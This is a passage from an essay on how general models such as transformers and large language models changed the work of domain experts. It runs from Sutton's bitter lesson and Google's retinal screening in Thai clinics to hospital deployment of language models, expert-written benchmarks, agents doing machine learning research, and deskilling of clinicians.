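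Rezaee's conclusion also applies only to language-based models, not to transformers in general. TabPFN, which the review presents as a strong rival to language models, is a transformer that was not trained on text. Chronos, a forecasting model, uses the architecture of the language model T5, but its input is only numbers sorted into bins. SaProt is also specialised in its tokens, which fits Karpathy's remark that fields still differ in how they turn a problem into a sequence of vectors. TiRex, which uses a redesigned LSTM, is a better counterexample to the spread of the transformer. Rezaee credits it with the best results on GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark.

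## 2012 to 2021: what happened to domain expertise

Rezaee found that specialised design tends to move to another part of a system when a general model arrives. Researchers had already argued about whether specialists' knowledge moves in the same way. In 2015, the linguist Christopher Manning told colleagues not to panic about deep learning, because language technology would still need people who understood language. In 2019, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, advised the field to stop building human knowledge into its programs.

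### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that in seventy years of artificial intelligence research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. When the amount of computation is fixed, adding knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it helps at first. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

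The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Computer Go followed the same course about twenty years later, using search and learning from self-play. Sutton's other examples are speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers abandoned SIFT. Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation could in principle work together, but argues that in practice researchers who spend time on one have less for the other. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

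The speech example is less clear-cut than Sutton suggests, since the statistical recognisers that won still used pronunciation dictionaries compiled by phoneticians. In all four examples, researchers also had an agreed way to score a program. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. That is good evidence of the direction vision research has taken, but not of how well a different direction would have worked.

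### Manning's domain problems

In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning (2015) responded to Neil Lawrence, who had said at a workshop that summer that language processing was like a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning. Manning answered that computational linguistics is the science of a particular domain, and that its central questions don't concern the best learning method. "The domain problems will not go away," he wrote. He quoted a blog post by Joseph Reisinger, who thought start-ups selling "generic machine learning" were ridiculous because machine learning is closer to design than to coding. Manning saw people in linguistics and language processing as the designers. He also worked on Universal Dependencies, a scheme for marking grammar the same way across all human languages.

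Sutton and Manning disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Sutton's advice concerns what to build into a program, while Manning was also thinking of the people who decide what the program should do. For example, a translation system can work without any built-in grammar rules, but people still have to decide what makes a translation good.

Manning's forecasts were partly right. Deep learning had not yet cut errors in higher-level language tasks by 25% or 50%, as it had in speech and vision, and he thought this could easily remain so. Google's translation system disproved that within about a year. He correctly expected deep models to add to the gains from word embeddings. He was also right to be unconvinced by the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who doubted that huge amounts of data and black-box learning were the way forward for language.

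The claim about designers held up worst. BERT and GPT have no component based on a theory of grammar, and they replaced networks that people had designed for particular language tasks. Some linguists had expected the opposite. *Never thought I would say this* (2015), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, welcomed Manning's article and predicted that deep learning researchers would ignore the hard part of language, narrow it down, or keep promising a solution in five years. One reader, who turned out to be right, replied that it was hard to imagine a system with specific insights from generative grammar outperforming a massive "dumb" network.

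Whether the domain problems went away depends on what the term covers, which Manning did not define. Parsing and translation no longer need their own methods, but choosing the task, judging the output and finding suitable data still take knowledge of the subject.

### Brooks's reply to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton six days later with six objections in *A Better Lesson*. In several, he argues that people still supply the knowledge, but in different ways. They design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, choose an architecture and a training procedure for each problem, and put what the system should learn into the labels.

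Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A person can tell the two apart by colour, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour in different light. In Brooks's view, using an enormous labelled dataset to teach the network colour constancy would be "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly.

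The remaining objections concern resources. Many of the networks of 2019 were too expensive for all but very large companies to train, and chips were improving more slowly than before. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Brooks wanted comparisons between methods to count everything each one requires, including human ingenuity.

Brooks expected learning to take many orders of magnitude more computation if a network had to learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image. A year later, the Vision Transformer left out most of the structure that builds this assumption into convolutional networks, yet at large scale it needed no more computation than they did. The spread of the transformer also weakened his point about designing an architecture for each problem. But DeiT, a version trained on ImageNet alone, depended on heavily altered photographs,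 and people had to know which alterations leave an object recognisable, so human knowledge had moved into the training data, much as Brooks described.

Labelling still requires less explicit knowledge than programming rules. A person can label a stop sign just by recognising it, but has to work out how colour constancy operates to program it. Experts often recognise things they can't fully explain, so labels can capture knowledge that nobody could have written down as a feature.

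### A standard network learns to grade retinas

Google's work on diabetic eye disease shows which knowledge a general method replaced. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors examine photographs of the retina for signs of this damage, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels and small bleeds. Much of the earlier software computed features that experts had specified, often to detect one kind of lesion at a time.

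Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, used Inception-v3, a standard convolutional network for ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained weights on retinal photographs and averaged the output of ten networks. Training used only the photographs and their grades, with no definition of a lesion.

The group paid 54 American eye doctors and senior trainees to grade 128,175 photographs, each three to seven times. One of them graded 62,508. For the tests, the group took the majority opinion of seven or eight of the most consistent doctors as the right answer.

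The program's task was to find cases that should go to an eye doctor, meaning at least moderate disease or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina. Sensitivity is the share of these cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of the other photographs that it correctly passes. In the main test, 683 of 8,788 photographs showed such disease. The program gives each photograph a probability, so its users can choose how cautious it should be:

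| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% | 66 | 150 |
| Fewer missed cases | 97.5% | 93.4% | about 17 | about 535 |

The more cautious setting finds about 49 more cases but also raises about 385 more false alarms. The network's output doesn't show whether this is worthwhile. That depends on how much harm a delay does and how many patients the eye clinic can see.

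The cautious setting had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9% on a second collection of photographs, from French hospitals. An earlier program had a sensitivity of 96.8% on the same collection but a specificity of only 59.4%, so it raised false alarms on 41% of the photographs without referable disease, compared with 6% for the cautious setting. The two studies used different reference grades, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

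The group also measured how much expert labour the program needed. Accuracy levelled off at about 60,000 training photographs, and collecting more grades for each made no difference. In the separate set used to tune and evaluate the program, however, using one grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5 lowered the group's performance measure by 36%. Specialists often disagree about diseased eyes, and in the main test they were unanimous on only 19.6% of the photographs that showed referable disease. Gulshan and colleagues therefore recommended spending more of the graders' time on the data used for evaluation.

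These accuracy figures leave out photographs the doctors considered too poor to grade fully, which made up 12% of the main test collection. When the program had to flag those as well, the specificity of its cautious setting fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. Bad photographs were even more common in the development data, where a quarter of those checked for quality were not fully gradable.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

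Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist in batches. The answer usually took one to two weeks, though it could take up to ten weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Google's system was meant to give a result in ten minutes.

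Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. It rejected photographs below a quality threshold to guard against wrong answers. The nurses saw dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. It referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload every photograph, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

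The rejection rate was consistent with Google's development data. Those data could not show how much trouble a second appointment causes for someone without a car or paid time off. The nurses knew this, and had some skill in reading the photographs. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Several said that doctors dismissed their assessments, and they hoped the system would support them.

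The network remained accurate in Thailand. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retinal specialists who checked every photograph as a safeguard. The problems in the clinics therefore can't have come mainly from the network failing to recognise disease.

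Other places have had similar difficulties. Retinal Physician's review *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% in community screening. In Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. A 2022 medical journal commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, adds missing electronic health records to these difficulties and notes that such practical problems had no validated solutions.

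Regulators gave developers little reason to look for such problems early. MIT Technology Review noted in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that American and European approval rules focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require a system to improve patient outcomes.

| Work | Knowledge it takes | After the switch to deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a detector for each kind of lesion | Eye disease, image processing | No longer needed |
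| Designing a network for retinal photographs | Machine learning | No longer needed, as a standard one was good enough |
| Reading clear photographs | Grading of retinas | The system did about as well as specialists, who still checked its work in the trial |
| Defining referable disease and grading examples | Eye disease | Needed, for more than 100,000 photographs |
| Weighing missed cases against false alarms | Eye disease, capacity of the clinics | Needed |
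| Taking usable photographs and deciding what to do about bad ones | Nursing, local conditions | Needed, and a main source of trouble in Thailand |

### Experts as suppliers of data

Eye doctors contributed to Google's project mainly by labelling examples. Three studies suggest that this has become a common role for experts and that developers often value labelling less than work on the model.

For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built systems for high-stakes uses such as health and farming in India, Africa and the United States. They were looking for data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes later ones. If graders misunderstand a scale of severity, for example, the mistake enters the labels and then the model, and may be noticed only when the wrong patients are sent to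 hospital. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and a lack of knowledge about the field of application was among the main causes. The figure covers only practitioners who agreed to an interview, so it doesn't measure the failure rate of such projects.

In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building systems for places with few resources about the experts who provide their data. The developers treated domain experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling and argue that experts should help create both the datasets and the models. Because the interviews were with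 developers, they are better evidence of developers' attitudes than of how well the experts worked.

Published papers show a similar division of labour. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers on machine learning systems that mentioned experts, non-experts or expert knowledge in their titles. They found no explicit definition of who counted as an expert in 51 of the papers. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Experts supplied data for training or testing in 37 cases and acted as informants about established facts or procedures in 32. Experts took part in design decisions in only four cases, and helped to decide what the system should predict in only four.

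A search by title misses many relevant papers and wouldn't have found the one by Gulshan and colleagues, which used 54 medical graders. Díaz and Smith chose this method to keep the collection manageable and describe their results as a snapshot. Papers also tend to leave out informal conversations with experts, so these counts may understate experts' influence on the design.

### Does a shared method push experts out?

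Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that uniform models make teams more likely to neglect domain expertise. Domain experts can advise a team on which data to use, how to represent them, and when an output looks wrong. But consulting experts takes time and money, and a team has less apparent reason to do it if a model already seems to work in every field. For instance, someone who adapts a vision model to process language may never ask a linguist how it could harm speakers of a dialect. Fishman and Hancox-Li also count people whom a system could harm as experts on its effects, and expect teams to overlook these people's views in the same way.

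The argument draws on the portability trap, a term from Selbst and colleagues (2019). Developers fall into it when they move a program designed for one social setting to another without understanding how it could mislead or do harm there. Selbst and colleagues trace the habit to ordinary programming practice, in which people learn to write modules that others can reuse anywhere. A transformer is an unusually reusable module, so Fishman and Hancox-Li expect it to make the trap more tempting.

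Systems for detecting eye disease do have trouble in new settings. Algorithms from five companies performed less well than the companies claimed when researchers tested them on photographs from nearly 24,000 American veterans, according to the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*. But a program with hand-built features could fail in the same way when the patients or cameras change. It would also have needed clear photographs in Thailand, and a fast connection if it ran on a distant server.

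The studies give clear evidence of only one causal link, which is that Google could do without people who knew how to design lesion detectors because the network learned its own features. None of the studies measured whether the same change makes teams less willing to consult experts about goals and working conditions. Neither set of interviews included a comparison with similar projects that used hand-built features. Díaz and Smith's collection includes papers from 1997 and 2003, but they don't report whether the role of experts changed over time.

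There is also evidence that the neglect predates deep learning. Díaz and Smith cite Diana Forsythe, who in the early 1990s observed developers of expert systems, which are programs that work from hand-written rules. The developers treated knowledge as universal rules to extract, and commonly consulted only one expert or a few. Their method depended on expert knowledge far more than a neural network does, yet their attitude towards it was much the same. Uniform models could still have made the neglect worse, and Fishman and Hancox-Li claim no more than that.

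Their argument has a plausible mechanism. A team that designs lesion detectors by hand has to discuss the disease with a doctor at length, and may learn other useful things. A team that buys labels can avoid most of those conversations. Researchers could test this by comparing projects in the same field, with similar budgets, and counting how often experts influenced the choice of task. In the Thai case, though, American eye doctors would probably not have brought up slow internet connections or patients' difficulties with a second appointment, even if the team had talked to them more. Nurses in Thai clinics knew about those problems, but designing features by hand had never required anyone to ask them.

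## 2022 to 2026: what deploying a general model requires

Google needed doctors to grade more than 100,000 photographs to train its eye-disease network. A general language model can attempt a new task from a written description, as GPT-3 did in 2020. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought this way of working to the general public in November 2022, and many organisations now deploy models without doing any training themselves.

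Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads every radiology report and alerts the right ward to urgent findings. Radiologists write a report on every scan, and an occasional one describes something that needs treatment within hours, such as bleeding in the brain.

### The steps of a deployment

The choice of model depends mostly on price, speed and whether patients' data may leave the hospital. A hospital that rents a model over the internet needs little machine learning knowledge to choose one. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs more, for example to judge how far it can compress the weights to save memory. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 language models on medical tasks and found that storing each weight in 8 bits did not lower scores, while 4 bits consistently did. It also found that commercial models used as little as a fifth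 as many tokens as open-weight ones, so a model that is free to download can still be expensive to run.

Someone then has to write the instructions, which consist mainly of medical decisions, such as whether a tumour is urgent if the patient's doctor has known about it for a year, or what should happen when a report says that bleeding "cannot be excluded". A radiologist can make these decisions, but a programmer would be guessing. Machine learning knowledge helps with the oddities of models. For instance, Warner and colleagues found that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question could change a model's answer, especially with smaller models.

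A general model doesn't know the hospital's rules or the patient's history, so the hospital has to supply them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program cuts documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector d. It turns the new report into a vector q in the same way, and computes

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

for every passage. The passages with the highest values go into the prompt along with the report. The model can also use tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search for the patient's previous scan, and ordinary software carries out the search and returns the result. This step mostly takes software skill, to connect the hospital's systems and to keep the model away from records it has no reason to read. People who know the hospital still have to say which documents are up to date.

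The tests take medical knowledge and some statistics. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that the program misses fewer than 1% of urgent findings. Even if the program makes no mistakes at all in the test, the number n of urgent reports has to satisfy

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299. If 2% of reports are urgent, a random sample would need about 15,000 reports to contain that many, and a doctor would have to read them. The hospital has saved the labels it would once have needed for training, but it needs many of them back for testing. Scoring the answers takes software skill as well. In preliminary experiments, Warner and colleagues found that their program marked correct answers as wrong because of their format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for something concise.

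Once the program is in use, the ward will notice false alarms, but a missed finding produces no alert, so someone has to read a random sample of the reports the program did not flag. This again takes a doctor. The hospital also has to repeat its tests whenever the vendor replaces the model or the radiologists change how they write their reports.

Most of these steps therefore require software skill and medical knowledge, but not machine learning knowledge. Software skill is also becoming easier to obtain. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers among individual users of Codex, its coding agent, has grown 137-fold since August 2025. The figure comes from the seller and starts from a small base, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account that its own non-technical employees regularly use Codex for automation, data transformation and debugging.

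### General and domain-trained language models

The main alternative to instructing a general model is to train a model on text from the field. BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023, was the best-known attempt. It had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training text was financial. Training took 53 days on 512 graphics processors. It beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, a general model. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of a set of questions about the figures in company reports, and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4's training almost certainly used far more computation, so the result shows that scale can outweigh specialised data, but not how much financial text helps at a given scale.

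There was a similar contest in medicine. In May 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In November, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with an unmodified GPT-4. Their method, Medprompt, adds similar solved questions to the prompt, has the model reason step by step, and picks the most common answer from several attempts, with the options shuffled each time. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 scored about 81%, below Med-PaLM 2, so its lead came entirely from expertise in prompting.

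A fairer comparison tests a medical model against the general model it was made from. Daniel Jeong and colleagues did this in 2024 for seven medical language models, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were better in 12.1% of cases, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest.

Results for specialised training are more favourable in studies from 2026. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compares medical models on several benchmarks, *MedMeta* (2026) tests models on writing the conclusions of reviews that combine many medical studies, and *MMBU* (2026) tests models that interpret biomedical images. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes small models trained further on German medical text.

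| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues | Six medical models and their general counterparts | Medical versions better almost throughout |
| *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* | Two small medical models and their base models | Medical versions better by about 17% and 20% |
| *MedMeta* | MedGemma and Gemma, with the source studies supplied | No significant difference |
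| *MedMeta* | The same pair, without the source studies | MedGemma better |
| *MMBU* | Six pairs, over eight biomedical fields | Mixed; one medical model worse in most fields |
| *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* | 7-billion-parameter models against a general one with 24 billion | Win rate rose about 3.5-fold after German medical training |

Part of the change since 2024 may come from better training methods. On MedXpertQA, one of the hardest tests, the best small model in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* was AlphaMed, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Another part may come from the choice of prompts. Warner and colleagues generally used one established prompt per benchmark, whereas Jeong's group tuned a prompt for each model. Tuning gives a general model more chance to catch up.

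A hospital can use any model on the market, however, not just a medical model or the base model it was built from, and general models have done better. The untuned Qwen3-8B had the highest average in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ahead of all the small medical models. In the rankings of Warner and colleagues, which measure how often each model beats the others, general commercial models took the top five places on questions with checkable answers. Baichuan M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.598 on those questions, just behind the 0.603 of a general Qwen3 model of the same size. On open-ended tasks it was ahead of the Qwen3 model, by 0.568 to 0.516, but behind GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The much smaller Baichuan M2 finished slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on those tasks.

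The two results from *MedMeta* are the most useful for the hospital. Medical training helped the model recall facts, but that advantage disappeared when the model was given the documents. This suggests that spending on a good retrieval system may help more than spending on fine-tuning. The evidence is moderately strong. Experts and language models both judged the versions with documents, but the difference without documents is based on language models' judgements.

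Specialised training still makes sense for a hospital that needs a small model on its own computers, works in a language with little medical text online, or can't supply the relevant documents. The German models fit the first two cases. Their win rate rose 3.5-fold, but a rise from 10% to 35%, for example, would still leave the larger model winning most of the time. The training also made the models wordier and prone to mixing languages. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) criticises the wider literature because many studies compare a model only before and after its extra training. A hospital can't tell from those studies whether a tenth of the training would have been enough.

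These comparisons concern language models. On genomes or tabular intensive-care data, a small model trained for the task can still outperform a general model, as the scientific and clinical comparisons above showed.

### Experts as authors of tests

When the model arrives already trained, experts contribute mostly by deciding what a good answer is. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, is the largest medical example. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. They helped to build 5,000 conversations, most of them between a patient or health worker and a chatbot, and wrote 48,562 different scoring criteria for the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score for a reply is

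(points of all criteria the reply meets) / (points of all positive criteria)

Suppose a patient describes sudden chest pain. Under the criteria, a reply gains 10 points for advising emergency care and 4 for asking when the pain began, and loses 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A reply that advises emergency care and recommends a drug but asks no questions scores (10 − 8) / 14, or 0.14. A language model checks the reply against each criterion, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. The best model at publication, OpenAI's o3, scored 60%.

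The weights on HealthBench's criteria reflect medical judgements that machine learning skill can't supply, such as how many good questions make up for one dangerous recommendation. Writing the criteria gives doctors a little more influence than experts had in most of the papers Díaz and Smith reviewed, although OpenAI still chose what to test. As Warner and colleagues point out, HealthBench mostly covers conversations with patients, so a hospital would learn rather little from it about how well a model handles radiology reports.

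GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, extends the approach to 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, which limits how precise any such score can be.

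Newer evaluations move from everyday professional work to research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI introduced FrontierScience, whose research section has 60 problems by 45 scientists, each with a detailed marking scheme. GPT-5.2 scored 25% on that section, compared with 77% on questions in the style of the science olympiads. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. An agent receives everything the laboratory knew at the time and has to choose the next experiment. Biologists checked every task, and the agent's answer is compared with the laboratory's decision using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

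The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They did better after a one-sentence hint, so they had the knowledge but had failed to apply it. If that is typical, the most valuable thing an expert adds to a deployment could be a short remark about what matters in a case. The scoring is somewhat harsh because a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only sensible one.

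Experts also have to agree before their judgement can serve as a test. For TASTE, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. Their first preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and dropping uncertain answers raised agreement considerably. Other researchers' choices match the answers in the final 92 comparisons an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model's choices match them 60% of the time. The hospital would face the same problem if two of its radiologists disagreed about what counts as urgent.

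### Models that do machine learning work

A hospital that wants to train its own small model would once have hired a machine learning specialist. Models can now do part of that specialist's job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

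The success rate varied widely by type of task, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights the widest gap. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. These failures matter for deployment because an organisation that runs its own model needs such code, though seldom at OpenAI's scale. The figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. According to The Rundown AI, an earlier OpenAI report left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, and people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

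Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a different skill, which is deciding what experiment to run and what to conclude from it. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or modelling human preferences. In each attempt, the model under test describes experiments in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The limit is 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts worked under the same limits with the same coding model. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score is

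compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed) / (computing time the model needed)

where both times are for reaching the same result. If the expert took 20 hours to get there and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching results that experts can also reach.

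In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which suggests a weakness that matters for deployment. The strongest human experts began by repeating a run to measure how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that wasn't already in the literature, either in 540 solutions from models or in the experts' solutions.

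In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks and withheld the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with models depending on a clear target. In the hospital's case, the target would be a set of reports with a doctor's verdict on each. A model could do much of the machine learning, but only after somebody with medical knowledge had defined success.

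It is less clear whether models can choose the target themselves. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to find the reverse. It compares over 90,000 research proposals from language models with papers that appeared the following year, and the models matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both can be right, because *IdeaTaste* measures resemblance to what people later published, so a good approach that nobody tried would count against a model.

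Progress is fast, so any of these figures may soon be out of date. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Keeping the skill to check

Testing and monitoring depend on the hospital still having people who can recognise a wrong answer. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) report a year-long study of whether that skill survives routine use of a system for planning radiation treatment, in a North American hospital network with five sites. The system, which they call RadPlan, is a specialised commercial product and not a general language model, but staff have the same job of reviewing a computer's proposal.

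The study involved 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who design the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff think aloud as they worked in 52 sessions. RadPlan was a success by the usual measures, as planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

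Experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the program, and one oncologist ignored it for patients with unusual anatomy. Less experienced colleagues were sometimes too confident in it, even on complex cases. This is worrying because today's beginners will later have to check the program's output, and they may never develop the skill that experienced staff fear losing.

The evidence for a loss of skill is thin and consists mostly of what people said about themselves. In the one practical exercise, which was informal, a couple of dosimetrists planned a treatment without RadPlan and took longer than they used to. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers changed the software during it by adding a display of colleagues' decisions and reasons. Some quotations have participant numbers that don't match the list of participants. The study is better evidence that specialists noticed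 themselves checking less carefully than of how much skill they lost.

Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports a study of colonoscopies in which doctors became worse at finding precancerous growths without AI after routinely using an AI system. Their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study, at four centres in Poland, compared 795 examinations without AI from before the system's introduction with 648 from afterwards. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop, but a relative fall of about a fifth within months is large.

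Some of the cancer specialists found ways to stay in practice. One physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before seeing it, and the closest guess won a coffee. One oncologist did a weekly session by hand and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI, which was both convenient and accurate. The hospital's radiologists could similarly practise their own judgement, and produce the data that monitoring requires, by reading a random sample of reports before seeing the program's result.

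### One task in three eras

The table illustrates how the same hospital might have built its program for urgent findings in 2010, 2016 and 2026. Real projects would have varied.

| | 2010 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Word lists and rules, with a support vector machine | Recurrent network trained on labelled reports | General language model with written instructions |
| Doctors | List urgent conditions and how colleagues phrase them; label some reports | Label thousands of reports | Define "urgent", write and grade test cases, read samples of unflagged reports |
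| Language specialists | Write rules for negation and abbreviations | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Machine learning specialists | Choose and tune the classifier | Design and train the network | Needed mainly if the hospital trains or runs its own model, and agents can do part of the work |
| Software engineers | Connect the program to patient records | The same | The same, plus retrieval, tools and access control |
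| Ward staff | Say which alerts they can act on | The same | The same |
| Typical failure | Misreads an unforeseen phrase | Learns a shortcut | Gives a plausible but wrong answer that a reviewer accepts |

In 2010, a program with "bleeding" on its word list might raise an alarm at "no sign of bleeding" until somebody wrote a rule for negation. It might also miss "haemorrhage" because nobody had listed it. Such errors are frequent but easy to trace, and adding a rule or a word fixes them.

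The network of 2016 would probably handle both phrases. However, radiologists often phone the ward about an emergency and note the call in the report. A network trained on those reports could learn that a mention of a phone call means "urgent". It would score well on the hospital's own reports but miss the emergencies that nobody had phoned about, which are the ones the hospital most needs it to find. The mistake isn't in any single line of the program, and finding it takes someone who knows how radiologists work.

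In 2026, the instructions might tell the model not to raise an alert for conditions that ward staff already know about. A report then describes a known bleed in the brain that has grown since the previous day. The model applies the rule and writes that no alert is necessary because the bleed is already known. The note is correct that the bleed is known but doesn't account for its growth, and a doctor who has approved hundreds of good notes may approve this one too.

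## Is it good for a field to rely on one method?

The hospital could have a second language model check the first one's notes, but this helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. If they were trained on similar text in similar ways, the second may also treat a known bleed as needing no alert, however much it has grown. A research field takes a similar risk when it relies on one method. Research groups can use each other's improvements, but a mistake they all make is harder to notice.

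Fishman and Hancox-Li approach this trade-off through the philosophy of science, where unification is usually considered a virtue. They ask whether four reasons for valuing unification in physics or biology also apply to machine learning, and find only one well supported. They then describe the risks, including the neglect of domain experts.

### Four benefits borrowed from the sciences

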